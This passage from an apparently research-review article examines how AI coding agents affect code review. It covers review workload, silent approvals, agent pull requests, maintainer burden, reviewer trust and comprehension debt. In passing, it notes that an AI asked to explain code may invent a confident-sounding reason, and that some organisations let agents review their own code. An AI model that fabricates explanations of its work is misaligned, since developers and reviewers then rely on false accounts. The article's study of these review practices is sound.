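| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number after, for every 100 pull requests before |
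|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests, up from 39, but there were also 50% more reviewers, so each one commented on about the same number as before. He et al. found the same pattern among individuals. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of detailed feedback to give. The number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold.

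Waiting times suggest that the company kept up by sending less code through careful review. The 90th-percentile time to finish a merged pull request rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Letting some pull requests bypass the reviewers shortened the average wait, as it did in the invented queue.

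Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to help analyse a sample of articles and Reddit threads about code review. In these accounts, developers often describe how overloaded reviewers skim and so learn less about the code, which makes the next review harder, and how some lose the motivation to review well. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test because it rests on what people say online.

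The review figures from He and colleagues' company also have less worrying explanations. Difference-in-differences measured AI's effect on developers' output, but the review figures only describe one company over time, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the fall in human review was deliberate. Human reviewers may also have written less when an automated reviewer had already pointed out a missing test, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But whatever the reason, the team can't share knowledge through a pull request that no colleague opens.

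### Did AI-written changes get less scrutiny?

The company labelled pull requests that it attributed to AI, and by the end about 90% of all pull requests had the label. He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. In the months after the June email, the labelled ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. They were about as likely as unlabelled ones to get a human review, and they went through no more rounds of revision.

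So reviewers don't seem to have let AI-written code through more readily than other code. Comments became rarer across the whole company, which points to the workload and the switch to automated review as the main causes. Chen and Stratton found that agents led to longer reviews with more comments, which also suggests that people don't automatically become less careful when AI wrote the code.

He and colleagues interpret the extra comments as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. That may be right, but the 20% refers to elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was looking at the code. The comparison also gets harder once nine in ten pull requests have the label, because the few without it may be unusually simple in ways the adjustment for size doesn't capture.

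### Why flat revert rates are only mildly reassuring

The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about the same, or even fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something, so reverts should have become more common if thinner review had let many more faults through. In the week or two after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more new features, by about the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

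This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team reverts a change only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best repair. Suppose the online shop's new payment code charges a customer twice if the connection drops just as the second card fails. That might not happen for months. By then other code may depend on the feature, so a developer would probably repair the fault in a new pull request rather than revert the old one. The check for later bug fixes would miss this too, because it counts only fixes made by the same author within 14 days.

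Growth in volume also distorts the revert rate. Some of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes, so dividing by this month's larger total makes the rate look too low. Even if the rate is flat, more pull requests mean more failures. If one in 50 goes wrong, 100 pull requests produce two failures and 310 produce about six.

He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain. Comprehension debt could also grow for a long time without raising the revert rate, because its harm shows up in later changes.

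### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Most pull requests by AI agents in public projects have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them from fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human involvement. The paper reports that people and agents both took part in 40.34% of the reviews, but its own counts give 31.09%. This error doesn't affect the 84%.

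Someone may have looked at a pull request without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests with no comments as unreviewed, so that group includes silent approvals. By a similar standard, 79% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied had no written human comment at the end of the study, and 61% had none even before the surge.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. But about 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% on the humans' pull requests. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

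Review habits may also have changed since agents first became common. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their public sample had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the roughly 14% for human-written ones. This trend is the opposite of what happened at He and colleagues' company, and it seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented less over time.

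Researchers also disagree because it is unclear who counts as a reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent for the split-payment feature, reads the result and merges it. The code has been reviewed if the agent counts as its author, but not if the developer does. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined 40.1% of agent pull requests. The rate of independent review for agents' code was higher or lower than the rate for human code depending on how the researchers treated that developer.

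When people do discuss agents' code, they discuss it slightly more than human code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations were 11.8% longer when humans reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human code, which is close to the 9% at He and colleagues' company. Some of the extra discussion isn't scrutiny. For example, in one exchange of 16 turns, an agent offered to make a separate pull request and then said it couldn't.

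Questions asked to understand the code also made up a smaller share of people's opening comments on agents' code (17%) than on human code (31%). Reviewers may have seen less point in asking an agent why it did something, or cared less about the answer. Either way, reviewing agents' code probably does less to help them build a mental model of the system.

Humans reviewed agents' code in only 2.3% of the conversations, while agents reviewed human code in more than half. At least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. These proportions don't describe GitHub as a whole, because Zhong and colleagues chose projects that already used AI reviewers heavily. Every conversation starts with a comment, so the data also can't show how often people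 approved code without commenting.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project, and the maintainers who review them are often volunteers. A company can slow down its own agents or hire more reviewers, but maintainers have little control over how many strangers send them code.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues (bug reports or feature requests). The study used each project's earlier history to forecast its 2025 activity if nothing had changed. More pull requests arrived than forecast, and maintainers merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the forecast.

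The forecast can't isolate the effect of AI, because anything else that changed in 2025 could also make the results differ from it. A falling merge rate could mean that contributions got worse, or that tired maintainers became stricter with newcomers or stopped reading their work. Maintainers' accounts suggest some of each. One said that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots to validate their code". Maintainers used to be able to tell from a newcomer's mistakes what that person had misunderstood, and teach them, but AI-written code can hide the misunderstanding.

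The best-documented case concerns security reports, which overload people in the same way as pull requests, because somebody who knows the code has to work out whether each plausible submission is right. The cURL project makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, and for six years it paid people who found security flaws in the tool. About one report in six used to be valid. AI-generated reports lowered this to one in twenty or thirty, according to Afroz and colleagues, so maintainers had to check at least three times as many reports to find each real flaw. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

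Automated review does not necessarily reduce maintainers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025. Reviews of human pull requests became faster, but people and bots also submitted more pull requests, apparently because review was faster, and maintainers' workload went up. Only the increase in bot submissions lasted, and bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge.

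### Who pays for the review?

A contributor with an agent can now produce a change in minutes and leave someone else to check whether it is good. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, and together they deplete it. One developer they quote was on a team whose six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day, or five each. The paper's 1,154 posts came from a search for the phrase "AI slop", so they show what people complain about but not how many people have the problem.

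A broader survey suggests that the extra work is common. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) questioned 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since these became common in their projects, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that contributors pass on to reviewers when they submit code that looks finished but leaves open what it is for, how it was tested or who will maintain it. Reviewers have to work those things out immediately, whereas technical debt may not create work until years later.

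The respondents said they demand more from AI-written code. The table shows the share who would probably accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
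| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for reorganised code, perhaps because tests can easily miss a small change in behaviour. The survey probably exaggerates the gaps, though, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, which may have prompted people to ask for one.

Many respondents also wanted to see that the contributor had made an effort. Of the 128 who gave usable answers about this, 57% described spending more time on feedback or teaching when the contributor had visibly worked on the change. When code seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45% described a more detached check of whether it was safe to merge. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

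Reviewers claim to be very strict, yet silent approvals and unreviewed code grew greatly at He and colleagues' company. Some of this difference is probably because people don't have time to review as strictly as they intend. Reviewers' positions also differ. A maintainer can refuse to look at a stranger's badly explained pull request, but an employee who does that to a colleague delays work towards a target the whole company is trying to meet.

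### What engineers name as the bottleneck

In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, released a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had got bigger. More respondents thought review had become slower (38%) than faster (25%).

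CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. A finding that human reviewers can't keep up is good for its business, so there is reason for some caution about the 45%. The direction of the results is still believable, because He and colleagues found more and larger pull requests in a company's own records.

Some 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. In Zhong and colleagues' data, which ended in November 2025, only 0.3% of conversations involved an agent reviewing agent-written code, though in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own. The 47% and 0.3% figures measure different things, because an organisation counts towards the 47% even if it uses agents this way only some of the time.

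In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. However, checking the tool's warnings is easier than looking for problems it missed, so a reviewer with a long queue may check only the warnings.

Teams could save effort by carefully reviewing only the riskiest changes, but 68% of respondents said their reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Few could learn this from past failures, because only 22% said their organisations track faults that reach users.

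## How well do reviewers judge code and explanations written by AI?

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with a colleague's, and in one experiment they looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. Neither result shows that they find more of its faults. General research on code review gives some reasons to expect worse judgement when there is a lot to read, but no experiment seems to have tested this directly with AI-written code.

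### Where the 200-to-400-line limit comes from

Developers often hear that nobody can properly check more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text, lists this among "rigid numerical limits to human code comprehension". The figure comes from a study at Cisco in which 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, ending in May 2006. Smart Bear, which sold code review software, supplied the tool and analysed the data from 2,500 reviews.

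AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, written by the people who ran the study, reports that reviewers logged far fewer faults per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. They call 400 lines the absolute maximum for a change and advise reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a developer would need 72 to 90 minutes to read the 600 lines of the split-payment feature, which the agent wrote in half an hour.

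The study doesn't show how much code a reviewer can review effectively. Nobody knew how many faults the code contained, so a low count could mean careless reading or clean code. Counting faults per line also makes reviewers look worse on large changes unless they spend more time on them. The developers typically logged about 15 faults an hour. At that rate, a reviewer who spends an hour finds 50 faults per thousand lines in a 300-line change but only 10 in a 1,500-line one, and might do just as well on the larger change with five hours to read it. Some large changes may also be mostly moved or renamed code, with few faults to find.

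The blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* criticizes the study for reading like a sales pitch. Smart Bear's commercial interest doesn't make the result wrong, and people probably do read 200 lines in an hour better than 2,000. But the limit is a rule of thumb from one company's records, and 400 lines of familiar code may well be easier to judge than 100 lines of dense payment logic.

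### Long lists of files

Newer data suggest that smaller changes aren't always safer. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Files from pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need bug fixes later, while those from very small and very large pull requests were more likely to need them. The researchers suggest that reviewers may lack context when a change is very small. But a later bug fix in a file doesn't prove that the reviewer missed that bug, and other differences between small and large changes could explain the result.

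In their data, the odds that any given file would get a comment also fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in a pull request, so ten more files would lower those odds by about 60%. Yet files with more comments were no less likely to need fixing later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that already has problems. Comment counts are therefore a poor measure of how well people review.

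Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and people tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) reports an experiment with 106 participants that varied which faulty file came first and which came last. The odds of finding one of the two types of fault were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find that fault in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. File position made no difference to whether reviewers found the other type. Later papers, including *Does Order Matter?*, leave out the result for the other type and wrongly report that bugs are "64% more likely" to be found in the first file.

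So a reviewer of the shop's dozen files might miss what happens when the second card fails just because that code is in a file whose name starts with "s".

### Code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people review code differently when they think AI wrote it. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, all written by people before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, with an invented prompt and date, and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a labelled passage that others saw unlabelled.

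An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked longer at labelled code, mainly at passages that took more than 20 seconds to read. On one 25-line passage, they spent 15 seconds (60%) longer. The length of the jumps hardly changed, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time over labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

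That conclusion relies on a narrow measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who stops to think about a line, then rereads it, will take longer without making shorter jumps. The label also came with highlighting and a prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, either to understand the code or to check the code against it. They might have spent the same extra time if a colleague's request had appeared above the code.

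In interviews, 20 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. People's accounts did not always match what they did. A test manager who claimed to pay little attention to AI-labelled code still spent longer on the files that contained it.

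Because the code was identical, the experiment can isolate the effect of believing that AI wrote it, but it can't show how people handle real AI code, which may be needlessly complicated or more convincing when it is wrong. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file but did not count how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra seconds helped them find more.

An AI label may matter less to people who use AI all the time. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers rate four pieces of code. Each piece came with a short message stating whether the author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank. The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, though some engineers may not have noticed it. The engineers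 rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it instead of a junior one. Three of the four pieces contained planted faults, but Butler and colleagues analysed the engineers' opinions and number of comments, not the faults they found.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured whether 385 participants correctly accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed it to a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This suggests that reviewers' accuracy depends more on how hard the code is than on who they think wrote it.

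### What reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers report much larger differences when describing their own habits. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written code, 24% trust both equally, and 11% trust AI-written code more.

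| Reviewers' answers | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask the author or prompter to clarify difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
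| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The respondents use about as many methods to check AI-written code as human code, averaging 2.9 and 3.0 respectively. For AI-written code, they rely less on the author and more on their own checks. When reviewing human code, 78% consider the author's track record, and about half sometimes trust the author's reasoning about difficult logic. Only 15% would trust AI-written code because it passed its tests.

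Reviewers run tests more often on AI-written code, but passing tests are less likely to persuade them to approve it. The agent may have written the tests too and repeated its own mistake in them. If it wrongly assumed that every order in the online shop has one payment, its tests could rely on the same assumption and pass.

Reviewers also want somebody to take responsibility for AI-written code. For such code, 34% would find a statement that a person can explain and maintain the change especially useful, compared with 16% for human code. Demand for a summary of which parts AI generated was also higher for AI-written code, at 36% compared with 12%. Simply naming a maintenance owner was no more popular for AI-written code than for human code, so reviewers seem to want evidence that the owner understands the code.

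When AI wrote the code, respondents ranked running it higher among the activities that take up their time, and ranked understanding its purpose and writing feedback lower. If they work this way in practice, they may check each change well but teach each other less about the system.

The survey can't show how people actually review. Khojah and colleagues' participants also said they reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not clearly show it. The survey's question about AI always came second, as in the survey on review costs. Respondents also had to imagine typical pull requests of each kind, and may have pictured the AI-generated ones as larger or riskier.

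### Does fluent code hide its faults?

Spinellis argues that a model's plausible-looking code hides its faults. This argument depends on reviewers being unable to reconstruct a model's reasoning as they could a colleague's. A colleague's mistake usually has a human cause, such as a lapse of attention or a misread specification.

Spinellis adds that reviewers have to judge their own understanding as well as the code, and people often misjudge how well they understand things. In the study he cites on the "illusion of explanatory depth", students thought they understood devices such as can openers and sewing machines better than they did. Fluent code could make this overconfidence worse if reviewers think they understand the code because it is easy to read.

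That study was about machines, though, and the students in the web-game experiment judged fairly well how much they understood their code. Reviewers have also always been able to approve human-written code without understanding it, but its author normally understood it.

Reviewers might even judge odd code better when they can't infer a reason for it. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study gives strange human code the benefit of the doubt because "they went through the effort of writing this, so there's probably a reason", but is immediately suspicious of strange AI-written code. This suspicion would help reviewers catch code that looks odd, but not the plausible errors that worry Spinellis.

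Researchers could test the argument by comparing how often reviewers find models' real mistakes with how often they find human mistakes in similar code. The existing experiments with planted faults don't do this. Oertel and colleagues, for example, inserted the faults themselves. A reversed condition added afterwards may clash with the surrounding code, while a model's own mistake may fit in perfectly. Singh and colleagues varied the label, which doesn't test whether AI's style of writing hides faults.

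Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues that used real AI-generated code. Telling 28 students where the code came from changed how they inspected and repaired it, and improved some aspects of their performance. A warning may therefore help, but the experiment doesn't show whether faults in human code would have been easier to find than those in AI-generated code.

Many practitioners share Spinellis's concern. Of the 158 survey respondents who explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and about 41% mentioned code that misses the project's context or business rules. The second group's answers suggest a problem other than fluency, because such code may contain no visible error. A reviewer who doesn't know that the shop refunds delivery fees separately could read every line of the payment feature and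 still approve a mistake.

### How summaries and review comments steer attention

AI also explains and reviews code, and its explanations and reviews can lead people to look in the wrong place. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer with automation bias might approve a duplicated routine because the tool recommended it, or overlook a missing error check because the tool didn't mention it.

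Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how starting from an automated review affects reviewers. They planted problems ranging from duplicated code to logic errors in small programs, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The developers did a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had prepared, which listed every planted problem and was presented as AI-generated.

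| | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already listed (average) | None | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems kept from the list (average) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

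Starting with GPT-4's findings did not help the developers detect more of the planted problems. If they had kept the 42% that GPT-4 found and caught half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. But GPT-4 and the developers probably noticed many of the same easy problems, so anchoring may not explain the whole shortfall.

Other results support anchoring more directly. Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the places it had pointed out, while those who worked from scratch commented on a wider range of lines. GPT-4's additional suggestions were less serious, on average, than the planted problems. In one program, it missed that the code wrote hexadecimal numbers in base 8 instead of 16.

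Neither kind of automated review saved the developers time, because they had to read and check the comments. They took longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the small rise in confidence. With only 24 reviews in each condition, Tufano and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, so its 42% is out of date. Reviewers given the complete list usually reported every planted problem, which gives some idea of what a better tool could do and shows that steering attention helps when the tool points to the right places. But they were never given a convincing review that left out one critical fault. Such a review may be the greater danger as tools improve, because a reviewer has little reason to search for what a tool missed if it is right 99 times out of 100.

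*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but found some wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

There is less evidence on summaries. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a coding problem, with or without AI-written comments. The comments significantly affected how much of the code the programmers used, whatever their level of expertise. But the researchers measured this by how closely the programmers' answers matched the AI's code, which doesn't show whether the comments helped them judge it.

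The same problem appeared earlier in the Cisco study. In about 15% of reviews, authors added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers logged hardly any faults in those reviews. Either the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers had checked only what the notes described. Smart Bear's team examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and considered other parts of the code. Even if the team was right, a developer who has an agent write the summary doesn't go back over the work themselves, so they may miss mistakes they would have found by writing it.

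### The experiment that is missing

The most direct test of whether volume damages judgement would be to vary how much AI-written code experienced developers must review and measure how accurately they judge it. No published experiment appears to have done this. Singh and colleagues came closest, but they varied the complexity of the code, not the amount. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of fault detection and confidence, but they propose varying the evidence that comes with a change.

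A good test would use professionals who already know the codebase. They might be randomly assigned to review either five or fifteen agent-written pull requests a day, with the same hours for review. Some of the changes would contain real agent mistakes that engineers had later found. Others would be sound, so that reviewers couldn't score well by rejecting everything. The researchers would record correct and incorrect decisions, and ask reviewers to predict what each change would do and say how sure they were.

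The experiment could be of moderate size. Suppose reviewers with the lighter load catch 70% of faults, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% under the heavier load. They would need about 350 reviews of faulty changes in each group. If each developer reviewed 20 faulty changes and every decision were independent, that would take about 18 developers per group. Developers differ in skill, so the real number would be higher, perhaps around 50.

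After several weeks, everyone would review the same small set of changes with plenty of time, to distinguish lack of time from loss of ability. If the group with the heavier workload still missed more faults, its members would probably have lost some skill or fallen behind in their knowledge of the code. Including human-written changes of the same size and difficulty would show whether AI-written code causes problems beyond its volume.

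The hardest part would be keeping the work realistic. A company would need to remove the faults before they reached customers, and reviewers who knew about the experiment might check the code more carefully than usual. Researchers would probably have to hide a few faulty changes among weeks of ordinary ones.

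## What do software teams report about code nobody fully understands?

Some developers don't realise how little they understand their code until they have to change it. Others know, but carry on because the code works and they have a deadline to meet. Their accounts show how this happens but not how often, because the people who describe the problem are mostly those who have noticed it.

### How students fell behind their own code

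The diaries Ahmad analysed come from a course at Karlstad University in Sweden, where teams of four to six students spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. Students could use any AI tool. The diaries did not count towards their grades, so they had little reason to hide how they had worked. Ahmad identified four patterns that increased comprehension debt and one that reduced it.

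| Pattern | Effect on the debt | Example from the diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting code as a black box | Increases it | When a student wanted to change the code, even the simplest syntax was hard to understand |
| Using code that doesn't fit the project | Increases it | ChatGPT didn't fully understand how the team's database was built, so a student had to adjust and debug its queries |
| Relying on AI for too long | Increases it | ChatGPT helped a student get started with React Native, a toolkit for building apps, but became a "crutch" |
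| Failing to verify | Increases it | ChatGPT gave a student a long solution that was no use, and teammates helped solve the problem instead |
| Using AI to understand | Reduces it | A student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it |

The evidence that students fail to verify AI output is the weakest. Most of the students quoted had noticed that AI was often wrong and were warning others to double-check it. Students couldn't write about mistakes they never noticed, so their diaries are a poor way to measure how many they missed.

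Code that doesn't fit the project is partly a problem of older tools. Many students pasted fragments into a chatbot that had no access to the rest of the code, whereas a coding agent can read the whole codebase. But an agent still lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, one interviewee sometimes had to ask a colleague why the code was written a certain way, and pointed out that the model "has no way to ask".

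Ahmad concludes that AI amplifies students' existing habits, so those who just want finished code build up debt and those who want to understand it learn more. This is plausible, but the diaries aren't enough to test it, because Ahmad did not measure anyone's understanding or report how many students fitted each pattern. The same student might also fit both patterns, pasting in code the night before a deadline and asking for explanations a week later.

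### Professionals who postponed understanding on purpose

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* draws on interviews with 20 people from 12 organisations, held between February and May 2026. Most worked at large technology companies, and all built AI agents for software work. Eighteen also used such agents in their daily work, and 16 said agents had sped up their coding. They had reasons to speak well of the technology, which makes their complaints more credible.

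One interviewee said a week's commits (saved changes to the code) used to contain a few hundred lines but now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" on reading them. Reading 10,000 lines at the 400 to 500 lines an hour recommended after the Cisco study would take 20 to 25 hours, and reading 20,000 would take at least a full working week.

Interviewees also found the code hard to follow. Agents often added new code without reorganising the existing code. One person found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. The agent had left the old version in, so readers had to understand both. Code like this may be easy to follow line by line and still make the whole program harder to understand. In interviews by Oertel and colleagues, eight participants, mostly less experienced, blamed their weaker understanding on generated code that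 differed from what they expected.

Several interviewees knowingly accepted code they didn't understand. One explained that if the code runs, you keep going, but when you later want to reorganise it, "you have no way to begin". Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had no choice but to move on. One of Oertel's participants was more relaxed and said that once the tests passed, the rest was "a problem for my future self".

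Haldar's comparison with a mortgage doesn't fit these cases well, because the interviewee who mentioned a landmine felt forced into the debt, and the person who chooses not to read the code may not be the one who has to repair it.

The study describes two main responses, neither of which restores human understanding. Some developers hand the code back to AI to find and fix bugs, then run tests to check that nothing else has broken. One interviewee proposed keeping the specifications, tests and other infrastructure, and having AI regenerate the code when it needs to change.

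The paper labels handing maintenance back to AI "53.9% effective". The figure comes from a follow-up survey in which 80 people who had built similar agents rated each practice from 1 ("very ineffective") to 5 ("essential"). It appears to be the share who rated this practice favourably. It is not a success rate, because the survey did not measure how many bugs AI fixed or introduced.

The 53.9% is an opinion rating, and it was the lowest of the 12 practices in the survey. Regenerating the code got 67.1%, but regeneration was still mostly an idea, so many respondents may have been rating how promising it sounded.

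### What happens when somebody needs to understand the code

Practitioners often report that nobody notices the gap in understanding until something breaks or needs to change. In the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, one practitioner says a fix that takes ten minutes for someone who understands the system becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does. Others describe engineers avoiding parts of the system they no longer trust. Difficult work then falls to the few people who still know those parts, and new colleagues take longer to settle in because nobody can explain past decisions to them.

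Like the students Storey taught, some engineers blame their problems on messy code when the real cause is that they don't understand the code. Asking the AI to explain a decision in the code can make things worse, because it may make up a confident-sounding reason.

In their review, Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers who accept AI output without thinking it through may lose track of how their system works, which would make them less able to judge the next output and more likely to accept that too. The review leaves this possibility for others to test. One practitioner it cites describes getting lost in their own projects after accepting features without reviewing them.

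The review can't show how widespread these problems are. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they would mostly have missed teams that use agents heavily without trouble. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's blog post. They excluded articles that only repeated Storey's argument, but many of the remaining authors were responding to it and may have described their own experience in the same terms.

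The researchers chose not to count how often each theme came up, because a count would only have shown what people like to blog about. Not everyone they cite blames AI. One practitioner calls cognitive debt "a human problem that AI amplifies".

### Taking responsibility for code one doesn't understand

Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led a 90-minute discussion with 22 participants at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. Their paper, *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), describes cognitive debt as consciously or gradually accepting that one does not fully understand parts of a system one is responsible for.

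The group agreed that a human must always be accountable. One participant said that nobody should be able to say "the AI did it". But they disagreed about how much the accountable person has to understand. One was willing to accept things they didn't fully understand if they could estimate how much damage a mistake would do. Another thought that not knowing how a component works inside didn't make anyone less responsible for it, as long as it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside.

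That second position works well for some code. The online shop's developer could reasonably accept an unread routine that resizes product photos, because a distorted photo is easy to notice and does little harm. The split-payment code is much harder to contain because refunds, stock and accounts may all depend on it, and the developer can't check it from outside without knowing which failures to look for.

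Van Heesch and colleagues also describe "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for permission so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. This is the researchers' own interpretation of the discussion. If they are right, frequent requests could weaken developers' judgement even when each request covers little code.

People seem able to accept responsibility for code they haven't written, or even read. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, describes a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. As AI contributed more, participants felt less that the code was theirs, but their willingness to be accountable for it changed comparatively little. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses public statements by four practitioners and concludes that all four hold humans responsible for the results. One of them, Armin Ronacher,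 reviews every line that AI writes, but the paper also quotes a developer who says, "most code I don't read".

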